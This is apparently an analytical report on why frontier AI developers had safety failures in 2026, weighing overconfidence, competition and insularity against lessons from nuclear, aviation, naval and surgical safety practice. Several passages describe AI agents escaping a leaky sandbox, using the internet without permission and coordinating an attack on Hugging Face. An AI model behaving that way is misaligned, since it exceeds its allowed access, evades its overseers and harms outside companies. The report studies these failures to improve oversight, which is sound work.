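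Robinson is a credible witness. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, described him as sober and thoughtful, and said that he had not arrived with fixed opinions about human extinction. But Robinson wrote after the attack on Hugging Face and, like Fischhoff's students, could not avoid hindsight. Some of his evidence also supports the explanation that the company was rushed, which does not require it to have been overconfident. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

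Robinson also wrote that the need for this kind of care is new, because today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months earlier. If he is right, OpenAI's methods were reasonable for years, and its mistake was to keep using them after the systems had changed. Zvi disagrees about the timing, arguing that a developer has to prepare for the systems it is about to build. He says the precautions Robinson wants would have suited the models of six months ago but will not be enough for the next ones.

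OpenAI replied in The Indian Express that it already keeps its models within what it can safely manage and slows down when it needs to. It also told reporters that it was working with more outside evaluators and expanding its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its reply assumes that it can tell how capable a model it can safely manage, and Robinson doubts that it can. OpenAI misjudged this in July, when it trusted a sandbox to hold models that could break out of it.

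The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a related charge before any of these incidents. His *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) used Vaughan's idea about the shuttle to explain why companies were giving AI agents increasing freedom. A language model's output is unpredictable, and an attacker can manipulate it. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly treat it as reliable anyway because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. He was writing mostly about customer products, where companies could see the risk and accepted a little more of it each time. At OpenAI, agents were already using the internet without permission in May and June 2026, but this caused no known disaster and the tests continued.

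### Do safety researchers have the same blind spot?

Robinson's complaint about missing expertise applies beyond the developers. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and his colleagues argue that many researchers who worry about AI wrongly treat it as an alien technology to which older ideas about safety do not apply. They quote Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who studied the AI safety research community and concluded that it had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with work from outside its own disciplines and ideology. On this view, hiring more AI safety researchers would bring in more people with the same blind spot.

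Kroll and his colleagues think these researchers focus too much on the model. Accidents often come from how several parts work together, including the people, the schedule and the incentives, even when each part works as intended. At Anthropic, for example, the fictional hacking exercise and the open internet connection were dangerous mainly in combination. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests or scores well on honesty can miss such combinations, even though a good result seems to show that the model is safe.

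The criticism goes too far as a description of the whole field. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has a long section on organisational accidents that uses *Challenger* and Chernobyl as examples. That section would not change how a company runs its tests if nobody there had read it. Robinson's statement that he never met a colleague from aviation or nuclear power is better evidence of insularity at OpenAI than any count of researchers' citations.

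Kroll and his colleagues may have a blind spot of their own. They reject questions about risk "from AI" in itself, or from inventions that do not exist yet, because these distract from how accidents happen in real systems. Until July 2026, hundreds of AI agents secretly cooperating to attack a company would have sounded like that kind of speculation. A nuclear safety engineer would probably have insisted on a second barrier around the sandbox, which might have prevented the attack, but she would have had no more reason than anyone else to expect the agents to organise. Insularity therefore explains the weak barriers much better than it explains the failure to imagine the attack.

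### The case for competition

The strongest evidence against overconfidence as the cause is what developers say about the danger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. In it, according to *No Lab Scores Above C- on Existential Safety* (Park, 2026), he argued that no company has solved the main problems of controlling or monitoring AI systems, and called for slowdowns and for safety standards enforced by outside auditors. He would be unlikely to call for these measures if he thought OpenAI could handle any risk.

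Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, blamed competition. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and wrote that both cared more about beating each other than about safety. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to stay ahead of Chinese developers. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Coxon called what the companies were doing "gambling", which people can do even when they judge the odds accurately.

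Earlier critics at OpenAI had also complained about priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems and left in 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). That complaint could be true even if no one at OpenAI had misjudged a risk.

Competition can make a company take a risk it has estimated correctly. Suppose two companies are racing and there is a 10% chance that one of them causes a disaster. If one stops, the other carries on a little more slowly, and the chance falls to 8%. If both stop, it falls to 2%. A company that stops alone gives up its business and reduces the risk by only two percentage points, so it may decide to continue, although both companies would prefer to stop together. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a fuller model of this kind, in which teams can get ahead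 by skimping on safety and none of them is overconfident. The danger grows with the number of teams, and it can also grow when the teams know more about one another's progress.

If competition is the cause, companies should be more willing to slow down together than alone. Their leaders' statements mostly fit this prediction. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier AI development, and Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. But agreeing commits a company to very little, and none of their companies stopped work on its own in response.

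The race may still depend on a kind of overconfidence. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that the founders of each main company set out to be safer than the last one. DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible rival to DeepMind, and the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic thought OpenAI was not safe enough. Suppose that each of two companies thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster if it wins and a 15% chance if its rival does. Each will conclude that it has a duty to race, but they can't both be right about which of them is safer. Psychologists would call this overplacement, and it makes each company feel obliged to win a race that the companies say they regret.

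Mallaby himself offers a gentler explanation. He thinks AI developers are like everyone else, both excited and scared by a technology, and that people have always accepted some danger in return for progress. This could explain why somebody joins an AI company despite thinking the work might end badly, but not why the company then leaves a test machine connected to the internet.

### Would less confidence have changed anything?

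A critic on the forum LessWrong thinks people often say "overconfident" when they only mean "wrong", and doubts that developers would change many safety decisions if they became less sure of everything they believe. Some developers seem to have too little confidence. They think nobody can predict how future AI systems will behave, so they wait and see instead of preparing.

A little decision theory shows where this criticism is right. A manager who wants to minimise losses should stop a test if

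$$pL > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the test causes serious harm, $L$ is the cost of that harm, and $C$ is the cost of stopping. Suppose that stopping would cost a million dollars in delays and an attack on another company would cost 100 million. The manager should stop if the chance of an attack is above 1%. Someone who is 99.5% sure that the test is safe will let it run, and someone who is 98% sure will stop it. For this kind of everyday decision, a small loss of confidence can make all the difference.

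The critic seems to be right about people who choose to build frontier AI at all while putting the chance of human extinction at 10%. They would probably carry on at 15% too, because the size of the risk isn't what drives their decision.

The other explanations also fit this formula. Commercial pressure makes $C$ larger. Ignorance means a manager lacks the facts that would raise $p$. A company may also count only its own losses in $L$, even when others bear much of the harm, as Hugging Face and its customers did in an attack by OpenAI's agents. Such a company would run too many dangerous tests even if it estimated every probability correctly.

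### When does trial and error teach?

OpenAI's defenders answer Robinson that nobody can make a new technology safe without using it. This is what roon argued when he and Miles Brundage disagreed about iterative deployment. Brundage thinks iterative deployment perhaps made sense for a short time around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

They disagree less than they seem to. Brundage doesn't object to the method if it only means getting some real-world experience. In the exchange that Zvi reproduces, he objects that releasing systems with known flaws doesn't speed up learning and "just speeds up shipping".

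A fairly good test for any particular release, then, is whether the company could have learned the same thing beforehand with less effort. Microsoft's experience with Tay partly supports roon, because the company needed a hostile public to learn how such people would treat the chatbot, though a few dozen paid troublemakers might have shown the same thing. The flattering version of GPT-4o supports Brundage, because OpenAI's employees already knew about the risk, and an afternoon of testing with a few hundred questions could probably have revealed the problem before the model reached millions of users.

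roon also credits iterative deployment with any lesson that AI has become too dangerous to scale much further. The attack on Hugging Face is the obvious example of such a lesson, but it came from an internal test, and mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released. The attack also taught OpenAI little about its leaking sandbox that its staff couldn't have worked out from what they saw in May and June. They learned about the leak without a victim and then got a second lesson that had one.

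A deeper problem with roon's argument is that it counts every outcome as a success for the method, because even when a release goes badly, the company has learned something. A company that accepts this argument has no way to discover that the method has stopped working.

Robinson takes a position between the two. He told Simon that iterative deployment worked well for chatbots but is not rigorous enough for agents that act in the world. A chatbot's bad answer reaches one user at a time, and OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day. But an agent can copy a company's private code, and restoring an earlier version of the agent would not undo that.

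Learning can also fall behind the danger. Suppose that each failure teaches a company enough to halve the chance of another, but that a failure of the next model would do ten times as much harm. The expected harm then grows by a factor of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 5$$

with each new model, although the company is learning quickly and fails less and less often. Its own statistics would show steady improvement. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but roon's side needs the harm from a failure to grow more slowly than the company learns. That was plausible when a failure meant a rude answer.

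Moving fast without full understanding can be safe if something else catches the mistakes. When OpenAI was designing its own computer chip, the engineers had a month left before a deadline and had not studied a set of improvements from an AI model. Brockman told Stratechery that they let the model look for more improvements and read its work afterwards. They had set up the design so that they could verify the result without knowing how the model had reached it, but OpenAI had no similar check for its sandbox.

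### Checking the explanations against the incidents

Each explanation predicts something different about the incidents of 2026.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Staff skip even cheap checks because they think they know the answer, and trust repairs that they have not tested |
| Commercial pressure | Staff know about the danger and skip the checks that would delay a release, but keep the cheap ones |
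| Ignorance that no one could have cured | No test or expert available at the time would have revealed the problem |
| Lack of care or resources | Staff miss checks without having any view of the result, in unimportant work as well as important work |
| Hindsight bias | The warnings look clear only to people who know what followed |

Failures to make quick checks are the best evidence about the cause. Loading a web page from one of Anthropic's test machines would have taken a minute and delayed nothing, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for skipping it, and unavoidable ignorance is an even worse one. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding, so somebody probably had a false belief about whether the machines were online and was sure enough of it not to check. This was very ordinary overconfidence, and it does not suggest that anyone at Anthropic thought the company was exempt from the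 rules that bind others.

OpenAI also left out a check that would have taken fairly little effort when it tested its agents without Codex's automatic reviewer. But if OpenAI removed the reviewer only because it was removing its safeguards as a group, the omission came from a lack of care and didn't require overconfidence.

The best evidence of commercial pressure is that the executives put the release schedule first when they replied to the two employees who were worried about monitoring. The messages were written before the attack, so hindsight can't have shaped them. But we can't tell from the reply whether the executives believed the warning and went ahead anyway, or found it easy to put the schedule first because they didn't believe it.

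OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July, after two days of repairs, looks more like overconfidence. An organisation under pressure that doubted its repairs would have had a strong reason to watch the first night closely, because another failure would delay it further. The agents got out again that night, and OpenAI did not learn of their attack until 20 July.

Ignorance explains why nobody imagined 700 agents working together, since even METR's Ajeya Cotra misjudged the scale afterwards. But it doesn't explain why the tests continued after staff knew that the sandbox leaked.

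Stratechery's interviewer pressed Brockman on why OpenAI had warned about dangerous hacking models in February but had not used its own models to attack its sandbox. Brockman answered that early in 2026, OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to build a sandbox as secure as possible on rented cloud computers, and that they had succeeded. His answer makes OpenAI's choice of sandbox harder to excuse, because it means at least some people at the company had foreseen the danger.

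If the July tests ran in that new sandbox, OpenAI trusted a design it had not attacked hard enough, which would be a clear case of overconfidence. If they ran in an older one, the company had a better sandbox and did not use it, and haste or poor coordination would be a likelier cause. Brockman also argued that an earlier search for weaknesses would have achieved less, because models from a few months before were worse at finding them. That is probably true, but the models that escaped in July were good enough to find the weaknesses in this sandbox.

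After the attack, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and had its Astra model search the company's own systems for weaknesses. It has also paused training and cancelled a release. Competitive pressure alone does not explain these steps, since a rival could have used the time to get ahead. But OpenAI also had more to lose after the attack, because another one could bring more lawsuits and tighter regulation. It would have responded in much the same way whether it had realised it was overconfident or had calculated that another attack would now do it more harm.

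Anthropic and Google had similar failures within months of OpenAI's, so one company's culture is unlikely to be the cause, although Robinson's essay could give that impression. All three companies were competing with each other, but they also hired similar people and shared many assumptions about how to contain a model, so competition and insularity could each explain the failures. A developer with similar staff but little commercial pressure would help separate the two explanations, though one may be hard to find.

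The most useful missing evidence about the attack on Hugging Face is the reason OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June for letting the test continue. If they wrote that the agents could do no harm from inside the sandbox, they were overconfident. If they wrote that stopping would delay a release, the cause was pressure. If they had seen forty similar alerts that month, all harmless, many careful people might have made the same decision.

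## Which practices counter overconfidence in hazardous industries, and do they work?

Nuclear engineers, airline crews and navies have spent decades developing practices to catch their own mistakes before they cause deaths. Good evidence supports a few narrow practices. The evidence for broader ideas such as safety culture is much weaker, partly because serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether anything has reduced their number.

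### Where the idea of safety culture came from

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were running an electrical test with a reactor at low power. They had switched off several safety systems and withdrawn most of the control rods, which slow the reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction as they entered the core, and the reactor exploded. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the calculated time between failures for plants of this design was 10,000 years.

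The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The group warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It also wanted large organisations to have an independent internal unit that checks safety and reports to senior management.

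The group predicted that everyone in the industry would read its description of safety culture and reply, "But this is what we do already". To counter this overconfidence, it added a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

At first, the group put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators, but in a second report in 1992 it gave the reactor's design much more weight. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* summarises the argument that on some vital points the operators had no written rule to break, and that nobody had told them how dangerous the reactor was at low power. The designers had known about the problem with the control rods since a 1983 test at another plant, and had promised to fix it but had not done so. This was a safety blind spot among the designers, and better rods might have prevented the explosion even if the operators had been just as careless.

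RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, says in its guide *What is safety culture* that the term still has no universal definition. This makes the idea hard to test, because a researcher can often find a definition under which any failed organisation lacked a safety culture.

### Five habits on an aircraft carrier

In the mid-1980s, a group of researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that they had become interested in catastrophes that seemed to come from the way organisations worked. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, later described five habits that such organisations share. A carrier's flight deck, where jets land and take off close to fuel and bombs, provides an example of each:

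- Preoccupation with failure means treating a small lapse as a possible sign of a larger problem. A sailor once reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His report grounded all the aircraft, and his officers commended him for it.
- Reluctance to simplify means not settling for one person's reading of a situation. A landing jet catches a cable, which the crew must set correctly to stop it. At least three people share control of that setting, and a senior officer oversees them.
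- Sensitivity to operations means keeping an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Sailors say that an officer who can keep track of everything around the ship "has the bubble", and they expect him to tell them if he loses it.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from errors that nobody prevented. In 1967, a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 people. Early explosions killed many of the trained firefighters, and untrained sailors had to take over. The Navy went on to teach firefighting to its sailors generally.
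- Deference to expertise means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck can suspend launches, and will not be punished if the suspension proves unnecessary, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

Weick and colleagues originally called the fifth habit "underspecification of structures". Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, adds that these organisations treat an absence of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. NASA instead took each safe return of the shuttle as a reason to accept more damage.

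Letting junior staff stop an operation works best when stopping is always safe. Leveson and colleagues point out that an aircraft carrier usually has little other traffic nearby, so a jet that abandons a landing can fly around and try again. A pilot who does this at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft. Stopping a test of an AI agent is more like the carrier case. If OpenAI had given any employee the power to halt its hacking tests in June 2026, a mistaken halt would mainly have caused a delay.

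The Berkeley group chose organisations because they had succeeded, so its work could not show whether organisations that failed behaved any differently. This is a serious weakness, and the reverse of the problem with accident inquiries, which examine only failures.

The successful organisations also had unusual advantages that frontier AI developers lack. The researchers described them as knowing almost everything technical about their work and using fairly stable technology. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes to aircraft carriers in nearly 75 years. The crews the researchers watched were also working in peacetime, so they could cancel a flight in bad weather without losing much.

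Hospitals have tried hard to copy high-reliability organisations, but *Safety III* (2026) reports that progress in reducing preventable harm to patients has been fairly limited since 1999, except in a few targeted areas.

### Would a careful organisation still have accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will cause accidents however careful their operators are. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

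Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable. In a system with interactive complexity, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to another, leaving little time to work out what is happening. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system, but a tightly coupled one needs central control so that everyone acts together. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both. Reliability researchers answer that it can centralise its goals and training while leaving many decisions to the people closest to the problem, as an aircraft carrier does (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Understanding and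 Avoiding AI Failures*).

Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable" is also vague. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each year and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance will both have an accident if they run for long enough, but only the first is likely to have one before it closes. If good habits can reduce a plant's risk from the first level to the second, they are well worth having even if Perrow is right.

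Leveson and colleagues make the more damaging objection that Perrow was wrong to classify whole industries, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple a particular system. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Air traffic controllers, for example, loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft far enough apart that there is usually time to correct a mistake. Designing a hazard out in this way is often cheaper and more effective than adding another safeguard, and it depends less on operators recognising their own errors.

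The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on America's nuclear weapons in *The limits of safety*. He used formerly classified records to uncover many close calls, even though nuclear weapons should have been an easy case for the reliability researchers, since the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for instance, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. A satellite had appeared on their radar while they were running a test tape of such an attack.

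Another of Sagan's cases shows how a safeguard can create a new danger. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber there to watch an early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the base from a mere loss of contact. If one of the bombs had detonated near the base, the explosion might have looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm.

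Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. But each side has conceded something:

- Sagan accepted that the military "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected", in a passage that Milan (2016), in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, reproduces.
- Perrow admitted that his argument might be circular, because he may have judged how complex an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. He did not give up his main claim. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009) reports that he still thought such accidents inevitable whether or not an organisation followed high-reliability practices.
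- Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, three of the original reliability researchers, granted that the idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in both experience and theory.

Leveson and colleagues note that the close calls Sagan describes could be evidence of either the military's luck or how well its defences worked. The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation in the 48 years from 1945 to Sagan's book in 1993 is also weak evidence of safety, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 6%.

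In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the case of an Aloha Airlines jet that lost part of its roof in flight in 1988 to argue that some failures come from limits in what engineers know and do not show that anyone made an error. Even a modest and careful organisation may therefore suffer accidents it could not have foreseen.

### Near misses and silent co-pilots

In December 1974, an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake there about six weeks before. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

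The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

Flying has become much safer since then, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports, because engines, simulators and collision warnings also improved. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Weick and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. A manager who rewarded units for reporting few errors might therefore reward the ones that hid them.

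People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to make a decision about a risky space mission. Those who knew that earlier missions had narrowly escaped harm were more willing to take the risk, because the escapes made the danger feel smaller. So organizations that collect near-miss reports also have to study each near miss as a failure that happened to do no damage.

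Airlines also had to deal with crews who would not correct their captains. In 1994, the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major American airline accidents involving crew mistakes. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. Captains may have taken the more difficult flights, which would explain part of the difference. But first officers probably also found it harder to correct captains than the reverse.

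At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, the captain firmly said that it was, and nobody pressed the point. The collision killed 583 people, making it the deadliest accident in aviation history.

In 1981, United Airlines introduced what is now called crew resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, but the review could not establish whether they had fewer accidents. These findings are fairly good evidence that training can make people more willing to challenge a confident boss, which matters wherever a junior employee is the first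 to see a problem.

### Submarines that have to prove they are safe

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has one of the best records of any safety programme. The Navy established it in December 1963, after the submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April with 129 people aboard. *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) says the most probable cause was a seawater pipe that failed and flooded the engine room.

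SUBSAFE deals only with keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. The builder needs objective evidence that every part that matters to these two aims is sound, such as a metal test or a signed weld inspection. An experienced engineer's opinion does not count. If a shipyard later opens a certified system for repairs, it has to record the work and prove again that the system is safe. In 1986, by contrast, NASA expected Thiokol's engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

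Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Three of these losses came in the 18 years after the Second World War, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by 2026. It has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has sunk, according to DVIDS, the American military's news service.

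Luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. Submarine design, materials and training also improved, and the British navy, which has its own safety arrangements, has never lost a nuclear submarine either.

Written evidence also depends on the honesty of the people who produce it. In 2021, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted falsifying strength tests on steel for the Navy's submarines. She had falsified results for more than 240 batches over about three decades. The Navy's audits did not catch her, but a colleague training to replace her noticed that somebody had altered the records.

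The Navy also separates the people who set technical requirements from the people responsible for cost and schedule. Rear Admiral Sullivan told Congress that his design and engineering office had authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). A manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a requirement to save time, and a third group audits the work. The *Columbia* investigators recommended a similar independent technical authority for NASA. Separating these roles is a sensible remedy for schedule pressure, but nobody has measured its effect on its own because the Navy uses it alongside SUBSAFE's other practices.

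### Imagining failure and inviting disagreement

A premortem is a much cheaper way to look for blind spots. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a project begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down reasons why. People can then raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because finding problems is the task.

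*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave fuller explanations when they treated an outcome as certain, but did not test whether the explanations were correct. The experiments therefore do not support the claim Klein cited them for, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) tested the premortem more directly, by asking 178 students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful for people who are overconfident but would make an underconfident team's judgement worse, and the study did not show that the students' confidence became more accurate.

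Other organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred choice. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined earlier experiments and found that this worked better than following an expert's recommendation alone. Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member had been told to disagree. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more original ideas, while an assigned critic sometimes led them to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

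Most of these experiments involved students who would not have to live with their decisions, so the results may not carry over to a company. But the difference between assigned and sincere dissent is easy to understand. A group knows that an assigned critic will stop objecting when the exercise ends, and after hearing him it may feel it has considered the alternatives. A company can't assign sincere disagreement, but it can hire people who disagree and avoid driving them out. OceanGate fired the employee who criticised its first hull. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", whom it describes as pathologically critical thinkers.

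### What surgical checklists achieved

Surgery provides the best test of whether a safety practice still works when people are required to adopt it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the first cut, for example, the team members all introduce themselves by name and confirm the patient's identity and the operation. The checklist is meant to prevent simple oversights and make it easier for a nurse to question a surgeon.

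*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that the death rate fell by nearly half after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. Ontario then pressed its hospitals to use a checklist and made them publish how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it and found no significant improvement. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) used a stronger method, randomizing the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist to separate its effect from other changes over time.

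| Study | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, two Norwegian hospitals | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The Ontario study's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so checklists may still have saved lives there. Even the small fall observed would mean 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations if it were real. But the study rules out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in the first eight hospitals.

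Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve, since their patients were already much less likely to die than those in the first study. That study also had no comparison group, so some of its improvement may have come from other changes, or from staff being more careful because researchers were watching.

A popular explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but such reports can be badly wrong. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) describes 142 observed operations at a children's hospital where teams often skipped items, even though the records showed complete compliance.

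This explanation is plausible, but no result could count against the checklist if supporters credit it whenever deaths fall and blame poor use whenever they don't. A fair test would record how well teams used the checklist before anyone knew the patients' outcomes. When Haynes and his colleagues surveyed staff at their original hospitals, they found that complications fell most where staff attitudes to safety improved most. This gives some support to the idea that attitudes matter, but there were only a few hospitals, and staff may have become more positive because they saw their patients doing better.

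### Does a good safety climate prevent injuries?

The same question about cause and effect arises in much larger studies of ordinary workplaces. A whole culture is hard to measure, so researchers usually measure safety climate, employees' shared view of how much their organisation really values safety. A questionnaire might ask whether managers ignore safety rules when work is behind schedule.

Christian and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies and found that workplaces with a better safety climate have fewer injuries. The link was stronger when climate was measured by a group's shared view than by one person's opinion. But injuries can also affect these ratings, because workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably think less of their managers and rate the company lower.

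*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) tested whether safety climate predicts later injuries or past injuries predict safety climate. A better climate predicted fewer later injuries, with a correlation of about −0.24 (−1 would be a perfect link and 0 no link). Past injuries predicted climate slightly better, at about −0.29. The influence seems to run both ways, and climate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in later injuries. Of the factors the questionnaires measured, employees' view of managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

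An experiment offers better evidence that managers can make a difference. In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety*, Zohar (2002) arranged for some supervisors at a maintenance centre to receive regular feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Those supervisors began to discuss it more, and their workers had fewer minor injuries, while injuries in the comparison groups did not fall. But the study covered small accidents, which happen often enough to count. As at BP's Texas City refinery, a good record on these does not show that a catastrophe has become less likely.

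## How do AI developers let others check their judgement?

Frontier AI developers have adopted versions of several of these practices, most of them since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The oldest is the safety framework, in which a company sets its danger thresholds in advance. This should make it harder to change them later to suit a launch date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found that all three companies had set conditions for halting development and release if their safeguards were inadequate.

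### Thresholds set in advance

A framework is most useful against dangers that somebody has already imagined, because the company then has to keep measuring them. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this and the attack on Hugging Face as the two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent. The framework had not prevented that attack, which began while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability.

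*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is the best-argued criticism of the frameworks. They reviewed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mostly in versions from early 2025. They think the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then write as if the list were complete. To show this, they added words they thought were missing, such as "we believe" in Anthropic's statement that its basic protections were appropriate for its current models. Tests have the same problem, because a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may still do it later with better instructions or more training.

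Their clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly persuasive model could be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. In the same document, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no danger outside the tests posed a substantial risk. It could not make that case for persuasion while also saying that persuasion was too poorly understood to include.

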